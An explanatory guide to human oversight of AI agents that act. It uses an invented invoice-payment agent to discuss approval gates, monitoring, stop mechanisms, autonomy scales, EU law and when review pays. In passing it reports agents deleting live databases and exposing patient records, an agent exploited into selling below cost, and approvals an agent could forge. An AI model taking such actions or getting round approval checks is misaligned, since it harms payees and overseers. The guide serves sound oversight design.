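# Human oversight and failsafes for AI systems that decide and act

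## What changes when an AI system moves from analysis to action

Human oversight of AI means the ways people monitor, check, interrupt or override an automated system. Much of the software that people oversee at work produces information, such as a forecast, a credit score or a list of suspicious transactions. Someone reads it and decides whether to act. In recent years companies have also connected language models, the software behind chatbots, to browsers, email accounts, code and payment systems. The result is an AI agent, a system that uses such tools to carry out a task in several steps. Some of those steps are actions, meaning that they change something outside the system, such as making a payment, sending a message, deleting data or moving a machine.

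A system that only analyses can still cause harm, but only through a person who reads its output and may notice that something is wrong. An agent that acts can cause harm before anyone has read its output.

### Four stages of one payment

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. An influential early scheme ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, with less human control at each higher level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They proposed the model as a basis for choosing what to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing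 it.

In this invented example, a company's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a day, averaging $2,000 each, and one in 500 of its payments is wrong. The company therefore pays out $2 million a day. Two of the daily payments are wrong, totaling about $4,000 if they are of average size. The table shows what happens to a single invoice at each of the four stages. The reviewer is the person who approves, refuses or watches the agent's actions.

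| Stage | What the agent does | A possible error | Who can still prevent a wrong payment | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the invoice and copies out supplier, amount and bank account | It reads $2,000 as $20,000 | Anyone who later compares the record with the invoice | Days, often until the invoice falls due |
| Analysing information | Compares the invoice with the order and flags odd ones | It fails to flag a duplicate | A clerk, provided she also samples invoices without a flag | Days |
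| Selecting a decision | Proposes a payment | It proposes to pay the same bill twice | The reviewer who allows or refuses the proposal | As long as the reviewer holds the proposal back |
| Carrying out the decision | Sends the payment order to the bank | The money goes to the wrong place | Only a person or a technical block that halts the order before it leaves | Seconds or less |

The times in the table apply only if the agent waits between stages. If the company lets it go from reading to paying without a pause, the days at the top of the table disappear too. A clerk who once had a week to spot a misread amount would then have only seconds before the agent paid it.

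The model inside the agent need not change at all for this to happen; the company only has to hand over a payment credential. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make the point generally: a model that reasons well may hold no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. They treat delegated authority as a range that runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue along similar lines that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, because developers can choose different levels of it for the same capabilities and the same surroundings. The company could have kept the same agent at proposing. (Some systems sit near the border, such as one whose risk score the staff always follow.)

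### Why acting is a different problem from advising

Speed is the most obvious difference. An agent that makes 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day makes one every 29 seconds. Two wrong payments among them are hard to see, but the loss grows slowly. If someone corrupts the list of supplier bank accounts, however, the agent misdirects 125 payments in the next hour, worth $250,000. A clerk typing in payments from the same list would make the same mistakes, but fewer of them in that hour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

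Actions can also be harder to undo than proposals. A clerk can delete a wrong proposal, but recovering a wrong payment takes a bank's help and perhaps the recipient's goodwill. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, cites agents in ordinary commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. It traces these incidents to the tools the agents held; an agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot delete anything.

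Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and used the company's own model, Claude, to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But almost half the calls concerned software engineering, where a programmer can often restore the earlier version of a file. The average is therefore a poor guide to the invoice agent, whose job ends in an action that is awkward to reverse.

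Agents also act in chains. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry the plan out. Each instruction set off about ten steps on average and sometimes over 100. (Anthropic counts reading a file as a step, so not all of them change anything.)

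The more steps a task takes, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. Real steps are not independent, since an agent may repair an early mistake or base all its later work on it. Still, a person who checks only the instruction and the final result leaves a good deal of the work unexamined.

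Some failures show up only across a series of actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A reviewer who saw just one discounted sale might well have let it pass, because it took the whole series to show that customers were exploiting the agent.

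Finally, an action affects people who never see the system's output. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that regulators have assumed that human users stand between an AI system and its effects, and that agents break this assumption. The supplier whose money went to a stranger's account did not choose the agent, cannot log in to it or stop it, and learns of the error when the money fails to arrive. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish affected people from both the party that delegates authority and the person who operates the system, and say that affected people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

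The number of such people grows when many companies build agents on the same model, because, as Stein notes, a fault in the model then reaches every agent built on it. Stein also describes wider cascades, such as many financial agents withdrawing deposits at once, but concedes that these are still mostly theoretical.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role when an AI system acts. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take an action, such as sending a payment, until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system sends payments by itself while a reviewer watches on a screen and can step in. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody approves the payments or watches closely enough to intervene, so the company learns of a wrong payment from its bank statement or a supplier's complaint.

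A reviewer in the loop can stop a wrong payment before it goes out, while a reviewer on the loop can usually prevent only later ones, unless the company builds in a delay. If the reviewer on the loop needs two minutes to notice a problem and react, about four more payments will go out in the meantime.

The phrases apply to individual actions rather than whole systems, since the same agent may need approval to pay a new supplier but not to file an invoice. Writers also use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell and colleagues use it to include people who give feedback, check output or label data, though an action need not wait for any of these. When a company reports that it has a human in the loop, it is worth asking whether the agent waits for that person before acting.

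People can also stop overseeing a system effectively while still being formally assigned to do so. Automation researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. Operators who mostly receive information passively lose track of what the system is doing and are then badly placed to intervene when it matters. For example, a reviewer who has approved 400 correct payments in one day may approve the 401st without properly checking it.

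### Approval, monitoring, automatic limits and the stop

Companies can put four safeguards around an agent, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

An approval step pauses the system before a single action until a person allows or refuses it. Monitoring shows people what the system is doing or has done, but it prevents nothing unless the person watching can also intervene. An automatic limit is a cap, permission or cut-out that blocks or halts actions without waiting for a person. It acts as fast as the system does, but it blocks only what its author foresaw. A stop mechanism, or kill switch, halts all or part of a running system. Someone or something has to trigger it, and it does not recover money that is already gone.

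These safeguards would perform differently against the corrupted list of bank accounts. Approval would help only if the reviewer compared account numbers, because the names and amounts look normal. Monitoring may reveal nothing until the first supplier complains. A cap on payment size would not help, but a rule that holds any payment to a recently changed account would catch the fault immediately. Using the stop mechanism after an hour would limit the damage to 125 payments instead of 1,000.

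A rule such as "never pay more than the order states" can be an instruction to the agent or an automatic limit. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), instructions and constraints inside the AI work as long as the AI follows them. An allow-list, a short list of the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take, operates from outside the agent and so holds even when the agent misbehaves.

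An organisation that can stop an AI agent may not know when to do so if it does not monitor the agent live. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives results from 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Of these, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, while 52% said they applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents. At least 13% of the organisations could therefore stop an agent but did not monitor most of their agents live. These figures are based on leaders' own accounts of their organisations. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

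### How far agents act by themselves in 2026

The tools that developers install for AI agents have shifted towards action. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them into perception, reasoning and action tools, which correspond roughly to acquiring information, analysing and deciding, and carrying out decisions. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show what developers install, not what agents then do, and about 90% of them concerned software development. Payment tools are a small but fast-growing part of the total. An agent like the invented invoice agent is no longer unusual, since 21% of the organisations that EY surveyed let agents initiate financial transactions.

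Most of this activity still involves a person in some way. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is the loose sense of the phrase. The true share could be higher, since customers may review the work later where Anthropic cannot see it. The sample also covers only one provider.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. New users switch to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, since users may move from approving each action (in the loop) to supervising and intervening when needed (on the loop) as they gain trust. But the interruption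 rate doesn't show how many errors occurred without an interruption.

Surveys of companies disagree about how much AI is allowed to act on its own. Help Net Security reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Yet the Russian-language article *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (Sostav.ru, 2026) reports that only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement. Differences in respondents and question wording may explain part of the gap.

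The move from analysis to action can also reverse. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two survey waves among organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56%. A different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop, since one month is a short time for so many companies to change policy.

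## Find where the system decides or acts

An action inventory starts with the agent's access, because a company that asks what its agent does will usually get only a job description, such as "it pays the invoices." Someone goes through every tool, account and credential the agent holds and lists what each one allows, including things the agent has never done.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes what a model chooses to do from what its permissions let the system do. The invoice agent may choose only to pay a bill, but if its bank login also allows standing orders, those belong on the list too.

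An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard may have only one entry in its tool list, "click". Chen and colleagues point out that a click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. The inventory for such an agent therefore has to cover whatever the logged-in account can do. Tools that run code or commands raise a similar difficulty. They are often easier to log than clicks, but one command can do more damage.

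### Drawing up the inventory

For each permission, the company records five things:

1. Whether it reads or writes, that is, whether using it changes anything outside the agent.
2. Whether the company can undo the effect, and until when.
3. Whom it reaches, including people who have never heard of the agent.
4. How fast it runs, and so how often it could go wrong before anyone looked.
5. What happens if no person responds.

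The table does this for the invoice agent as the company first set it up. (The details are as invented as the rest of the example.)

| Permission | Reads or writes | Can the company undo it? | Whom it reaches | Speed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open invoices and look up orders | Reads | Nothing to undo | Nobody outside the company | Seconds | Nothing changes |
| Look up a supplier on an outside website | Reads, but also sends data out | No | The website's operator and the supplier | Seconds, up to 1,000 times a day | The data has already left |
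| Flag an invoice as suspicious | Writes to the company's records | Yes, a clerk can clear the flag | The supplier, who waits for the money | Seconds | The invoice stays on hold |
| Email a supplier | Writes | No, once it has gone | The supplier | Waits for a clerk's approval | The draft stays unsent |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Writes | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | The supplier and whoever holds the new account | Takes effect after 24 hours | The change takes effect |
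| Send a payment order to the bank | Writes | Only with the bank's help and perhaps the recipient's | The supplier, or a stranger | One every 29 seconds | The money leaves |

Changing a supplier's account number moves no money, so a description of the agent's job could easily leave it out. But if the agent gets the number wrong for a supplier that sends ten invoices a day, about $20,000 a day goes to the wrong account.

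The last column deserves the most attention. A clerk can refuse any email or account change, but on a day when she is ill, no emails go out and every account change takes effect. Holding a suspicious invoice is safer for the company's money, but it may harm a small supplier that needs the payment to pay wages.

### Four hard cases

A practical test of whether a system is analysing or acting is to suppose that its output is wrong and ask who would have to notice before it affected anybody. The system is still analysing if someone has the time and information to notice the error. If nobody does, it is acting, even if the company calls it analysis.

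When an agent looks something up online, its request sends information to another organisation's server. If the invoice agent checks a supplier by sending the name, account number and amount to an outside website, it has disclosed all three before any answer comes back. This may be logged as reading, but it is an action because nobody can notice the mistake in time to prevent the disclosure. The company also doesn't fully control what prompts the request. Chen and colleagues note that an agent's input can mix the user's wishes with text that an attacker has planted.

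An agent can also decide things by ranking them. Suppose it ranks the day's 1,000 invoices by how suspicious they look and shows a clerk only the top 20. The clerk decides about those 20, but the agent has already decided about the other 980, because nobody will look at them. If a wrong payment is among the 980, the clerk can't catch it, however careful she is. It is better to let her see all 1,000, though few people will scroll down to the 900th.

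An alert only informs people unless the system acts when they ignore it. For example, a notice telling a clerk that a new bank account will take effect in 24 hours is a delayed action, because the account takes effect unless the clerk stops it. If one program raises the alert and another carries out the default response, the inventory should list them together, because each would look low-risk alone.

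The hardest case is a risk score that staff almost always follow, because a person still formally makes the final decision. Suppose a clerk refuses to pay 98 of every 100 invoices that the agent scores as likely fraud. She may have checked each one and agreed if all 98 were fraudulent, but she was probably just following the score if half of them were genuine. A high rate of agreement is therefore a warning sign that staff aren't checking cases themselves, but it doesn't prove it. In a German dispute over credit scores, the EU's highest court had to say when such a score counts as a decision.

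### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies businesses with scores estimating how likely people are to make their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

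The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

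The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, sets out three conditions for an automated decision. There must be a decision, a term the judges held is broad enough to include the result of a credit-score calculation. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed, since SCHUFA's software produced the score. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, and here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

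SCHUFA's position had some logic, since it lends no money and turns nobody away. But the CJEU saw that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in protection. The rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain the score, even though it could, and any duty to explain it might fall on the bank, which generally did not have the information.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

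The judges' answer applies where a bank "draws strongly" on the score, but they did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. The ruling would be harder to apply to a bank that departs from the score one time in five than to SCHUFA's clients. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether a German exemption permits the scoring anyway.

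Article 22 protects people, not companies, so it can apply to a fraud score for a freelance designer but not to one for a limited company. If the clerk almost always withholds payment when the agent scores an invoice as fraudulent, the score itself could count as a decision about the designer.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, draws a similar line for a different purpose. It imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems, including those intended for certain uses in eight areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 6(3) exempts such a system if its provider, the organisation that puts it on the market, intends it to do one of four modest things:

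- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. Preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files, come before the assessment. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but one that recommends what to do in the particular case does not, even though the officer still makes the decision. Of the four stages of a payment, gathering information may be preparatory, but proposing the payment is not.

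Under the draft, software that files visa documents into fixed folders may count as performing a narrow procedural task, but not if it hides documents, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or labels some of them "less useful".

The exemption has three limits. A system that has one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict their reliability or performance at work. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a hiring agent into a sorter, a searcher and a scorer and exempting each. The European Commission would judge linked parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and it mentions agents specifically. Finally, requiring a person to approve the result does not make a system exempt, because human oversight is itself a duty that Article 14 attaches to high-risk systems.

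Providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

Article 6(3) and the SCHUFA judgment can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Article 6(3) depends on the intended use, which the provider must assess before the system goes on the market, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on what banks did with the score. A tool sold as background information may therefore start as preparation for a decision and become decisive once busy staff rely on it. The European Commission warns that a buyer who changes the tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties.

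All this is provisional because the guidelines are a non-binding draft and only the CJEU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The final version is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The duties for systems in the eight areas apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Paying suppliers is not one of the eight areas, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk and needs no exemption. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. However, the legal category is a poor measure of what an agent can do. The invoice agent, for example, pays out $2 million a day.

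### Why one level of autonomy is not enough

Many organisations would rather give an agent one overall rating than rate it row by row. The best-known scale for this comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on operating undersea vehicles remotely. Researchers often use the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The table paraphrases that version's ten levels and shows where the invoice agent's actions fall.

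| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Emails to suppliers |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | Changes to bank accounts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Payments and flags, which appear on the clerk's screen |
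| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Web lookups, which appear only in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | |

The agent's five kinds of action fall at four different levels. Their average is 6.6, which matches none of them. The highest level, 8, belongs to the web lookups, although a wrong payment usually does more harm. The company would therefore focus on the wrong risk if it used either the average or the maximum, because the scale measures how little a person is involved, not how much harm an action can do.

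Recent scales for AI agents describe the relationship differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
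5. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale fits a single decision. The newer scale is better at describing collaboration because it fits a whole task, in which the user and the agent may pass work back and forth. However, it has no level for a time-limited veto, so the bank-account changes fit it badly. At its approver level, the agent asks before some actions and takes all the others by itself, so two agents at that level could differ completely in which actions they ask about. Converting one scale into another is also imprecise. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels only to "indicative ranges" on the 1978 scale.

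Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. The agent attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen accuracy, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user gets more involved each round until it succeeds. The invoice agent pays 99.8% of invoices correctly, so it would reach level 5 at a threshold of 99%, but the rating would not show where the money for the other 0.2% went. Feng and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in companies' safety frameworks, since an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something may be about as risky as one that needs none.

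A single rough rating can still help a company with 200 agents decide which to examine first, but it is a poor basis for deciding what any one agent may do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Zhu and Cai object that a single scale of autonomy hides the variables that most strongly determine risk. Besides authority, they would consider how long an agent's goals and credentials last and how directly its actions affect the outside world. For instance, a standing order set up by an agent keeps making payments after the agent has stopped.

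*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) more usefully defines autonomy separately from permission. Its scale runs from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can hand part of its authority to other agents. At A2 it acts only after approval, and at A3 it acts alone within set bounds. One agent could then have permission to change bank accounts at A2 and to pay suppliers at A3.

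This adds a column to the inventory, giving a level for each permission beside the entries on reach and reversibility. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's autonomy certificate when its tools or surroundings change, because a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, creates new occasions to ask for approval. The inventory will also go out of date, so the company should revise the invoice agent's entries whenever someone gives the agent another login.

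## Choose which actions need approval and build the approval step

Once the company knows what its agent can do, it has to decide which actions need a person's approval. An agent that sends a payment every 29 seconds would overwhelm anyone who had to approve every action.

Sorting actions first greatly reduces the number a person must review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which software blocks actions the company has forbidden, allows those that are clearly low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The company might forbid standing orders, allow the agent to open invoices, and require approval for payments and changes to bank accounts. Some coding agents use a simpler boundary. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex interrupts its user only when an action would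 leave the sandbox, an isolated area that contains mistakes. An agent that pays suppliers cannot be confined this way because its job is to make real payments.

### Five ways to involve a person

A company can bring a person in before, during or after an action. The table sets out five ways to do it.

| Option | Where it works well | Main weakness | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
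| Approval before each action | Large or irreversible actions, and unfamiliar cases | Slow, and tiring for the reviewer | Large payments and first payments to new suppliers |
| Approval of a plan | Long tasks made of many small steps | The plan leaves out details that matter | The order in which to clear a backlog of invoices |
| A delay in which a person can veto | Actions that can wait and are usually right | The action goes ahead if nobody looks | Medium-sized payments not yet due |
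| Live monitoring | Faults that show up as a pattern | Usually too late for the action that reveals the fault | A screen showing payments per hour and per supplier |
| Later review | Cheap or reversible actions | Prevents only future errors | Flags on suspicious invoices, and a sample of small payments |

Reversibility matters most in choosing which actions need approval, because a later review can repair the damage only if the action can be undone. A reviewer can remove a mistaken flag but cannot unsend an email.

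Speed also limits which actions a person can review, but a delay can make up for it. If the company holds each payment for an hour, the reviewer has an hour to cancel it, and a supplier whose invoice is due next week is still paid on time.

There is reason to ask for approval of unfamiliar actions, even small ones. The agent's error rate is based mostly on payments to suppliers it has paid many times, so it is a poor predictor of mistakes on an invoice from a new supplier in an unfamiliar currency.

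The choice between approval and a veto depends on what should happen when nobody responds. The company should replace the 24-hour veto on bank account changes with an approval requirement, because one wrong account number could misdirect $20,000 a day.

### When approval pays for itself

The size of the harm determines how much checking is worth paying for. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss the company could not recover, *d* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer detects and prevents) and *c* the cost of one review. Approval pays when

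*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. The invoice agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, so *p* is 0.002. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments and spends two minutes on each review at $30 an hour, so that *d* is 0.6 and *c* is $1. Approval is then worth its cost when the unrecoverable loss exceeds 1 ÷ (0.002 × 0.6), or about $833.

| Payment | *p* | *L* | Loss prevented per review | Worth $1? |
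|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to a regular supplier | 0.002 | $300 | $0.36 | No |
| $2,000 to a regular supplier | 0.002 | $2,000 | $2.40 | Yes |
| The same $2,000, if the bank could recover 70% | 0.002 | $600 | $0.72 | No |
| $300 to an account that changed this week | 0.05 (assumed) | $300 | $9.00 | Yes |

Reviewing all 1,000 payments would take 33 hours a day, the work of just over four full-time people, and cost $1,000. If the company could recover none of the money it lost, the reviews would prevent $2,400 of losses, so even reviewing every payment would save more than it cost.

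Reviewing only the larger invoices would save more money than reviewing all of them. Suppose 700 of the invoices average $300 and the other 300 average about $5,970, which keeps the overall average at $2,000. Reviewing the 300 larger ones takes ten hours, costs $300 and prevents about $2,150 of losses. Reviewing the other 700 as well would cost another $700 and prevent only about $250 more in losses.

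The rule is a simple case of the value of information, a concept from decision theory. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies this concept to a robot that has failed at a task and can either try the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, it should ask, because the expected loss is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking. If its diagnoses are right 80% of the time, it should act, because the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8. The diagnostic accuracy above which the robot should act also depends on the penalty for asking a question. If that penalty is high enough, the robot should never ask.

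*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) develops a loss-sensitive rule for sending uncertain invoices and bank statements to people. Its framework accounts for the cost of review, how effective the reviewers are, and how many cases they can handle. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no test of it.

Reviewer capacity is often the tighter limit. A reviewer who needs two minutes per payment can check 240 in an eight-hour day. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a fixed number of reviews is best used on the cases with the largest expected saving, which may not be the largest payments. With the figures above, reviewing a $2,000 payment to a newly changed account saves about $59 on average after the cost of the review, while reviewing a routine $20,000 payment saves about $23. The same proof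 shows diminishing returns, so a second reviewer saves less than the first.

The $1 cost also applies only if nothing else is waiting for the reviewer. Four reviewers can check 960 payments a day, so if all 1,000 needed approval, the backlog would grow by 40 every day. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore counts the extra waiting that each review causes as part of the cost of that review. As the queue grows, *c* rises and fewer payments are worth checking.

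The catch rate is the least reliable number here. If the reviewer catches only 10% of wrong payments, the threshold rises from $833 to $5,000. A company that assumes a catch rate instead of measuring it may therefore be paying for reviews that prevent very little.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

Reviewers also refuse correct payments. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of them and each refusal costs $20 in delay and correspondence, the average review costs about 20 cents more and the threshold rises to about $1,000. This cost is easy to add to the rule, but other omissions are harder to fix.

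One is the rare catastrophe. Suppose some fault could make a single payment lose the company $5 million. If the chance is one in a million per payment, a review prevents $3 of loss on average and is worth its cost. If the chance is one in ten million, it prevents 30 cents and isn't. The company can't tell from its own records which chance is right, because it would take about 40 years to make ten million payments. Averages are also the wrong guide if a $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, because it wouldn't survive to benefit from the money it saved by skipping reviews.

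The rule also counts only the company's own loss. If the agent sends a freelancer's $500 to a stranger, the company may recover the money within a month and set *L* near zero, even though the freelancer missed her rent. The company can include such harm in *L*, but the rule doesn't require it, and the freelancer has no say in the figure.

Finally, the rule assumes that errors are independent, but they can share a cause. If someone corrupts the list of bank accounts, 125 payments go wrong in an hour. A review can then be more valuable than the rule suggests, because catching one wrong payment can prevent later ones. Suppose a reviewer checks every tenth payment, whatever its size, against a separate record of account numbers. If she catches 60% of the wrong ones, five checks will reveal the fault 99% of the time and take about 24 minutes to complete. This is a good reason to sample small payments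 that aren't worth reviewing individually. But a reviewer who compares only names and amounts will miss all 125, even if she catches 60% of wrong payments on average.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds a model for errors that spread because later actions rest on earlier unchecked ones. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm of one such action and β the strength of the spread. The average cost per action is then

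(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + β*a*)

Without any spread (β = 0), the company should review every action if *h* exceeds *c*, and none otherwise. If errors spread and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2β*h*), up to a maximum of 1. In the book's example, the expected harm is a third of the review cost and the best share to leave unreviewed is 0.78. A person should review about a fifth of the actions, although the rule for β = 0 would have them review none. The exact share depends on β, which few companies could estimate with confidence. The model also ignores reviewers' mistakes and treats all actions as alike, so it can help a company decide how many actions to review, but not which ones.

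### How the approval step works

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives a two-part test for approvals. Someone who takes control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be bound to the exact action the system then carries out. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window fails the first part because the agent could produce it itself. An approval of "the payment run" fails the second because the agent could still change the payments afterwards.

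To pass both parts, the company can put a separate program, often called a gateway, between the agent and the bank. Only the gateway holds the bank credential. A payment then goes through seven steps.

1. **Pause and save.** The agent submits a payment order. The gateway holds it and saves the state of the task, so the agent can work on other invoices in the meantime.
2. **Show the action and its evidence.** The gateway displays the payee, account number and amount taken from the order itself, next to the invoice.
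3. **Take the decision.** The reviewer approves, refuses or edits the payment.
4. **Bind the approval.** The gateway ties the approval to those exact details, for one payment only and for a limited time.
5. **Refuse on timeout.** If nobody answers by the deadline, the payment stays unsent.
6. **Log.** The gateway records what the reviewer saw, what she decided and when.
7. **Resume.** The gateway checks that the details still match, sends the payment and lets the agent continue with the task.

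Common standards already support the pause, and Zhu and Cai describe two of them. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools, allows requests for a person's input in the middle of a task, which the person can accept, reject or cancel. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange work, has an "input-required" state, from which a task can continue under the same identifiers once the answer arrives. Neither protocol checks whether the reviewer understands what they are approving.

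The information shown to the reviewer matters as much as the pause. Lonkar proposes a packet of evidence for each value that a system reads from a financial document, containing the value, the exact text on the page and its location, any conversion the system applied, the system's confidence and the result of any consistency check. If the system has read $2,000 as $20,000, the reviewer can see the two figures side by side. The reviewer should also see when the supplier's account number last changed, because a wrong account number looks as plausible as the right one.

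The display should come from the payment order, not from the agent's description of it. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. When the models saw the agent's description, they caught 30% of the harmful actions. When they saw a card that trusted software had generated from the actual action, they caught 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part in the experiment, so it is still unknown how much the card would help a human reviewer.

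Letting the reviewer edit a payment saves work, but the gateway should treat the edited version as a new payment. If she corrects the amount, the gateway should bind her approval to the corrected order and discard the old one.

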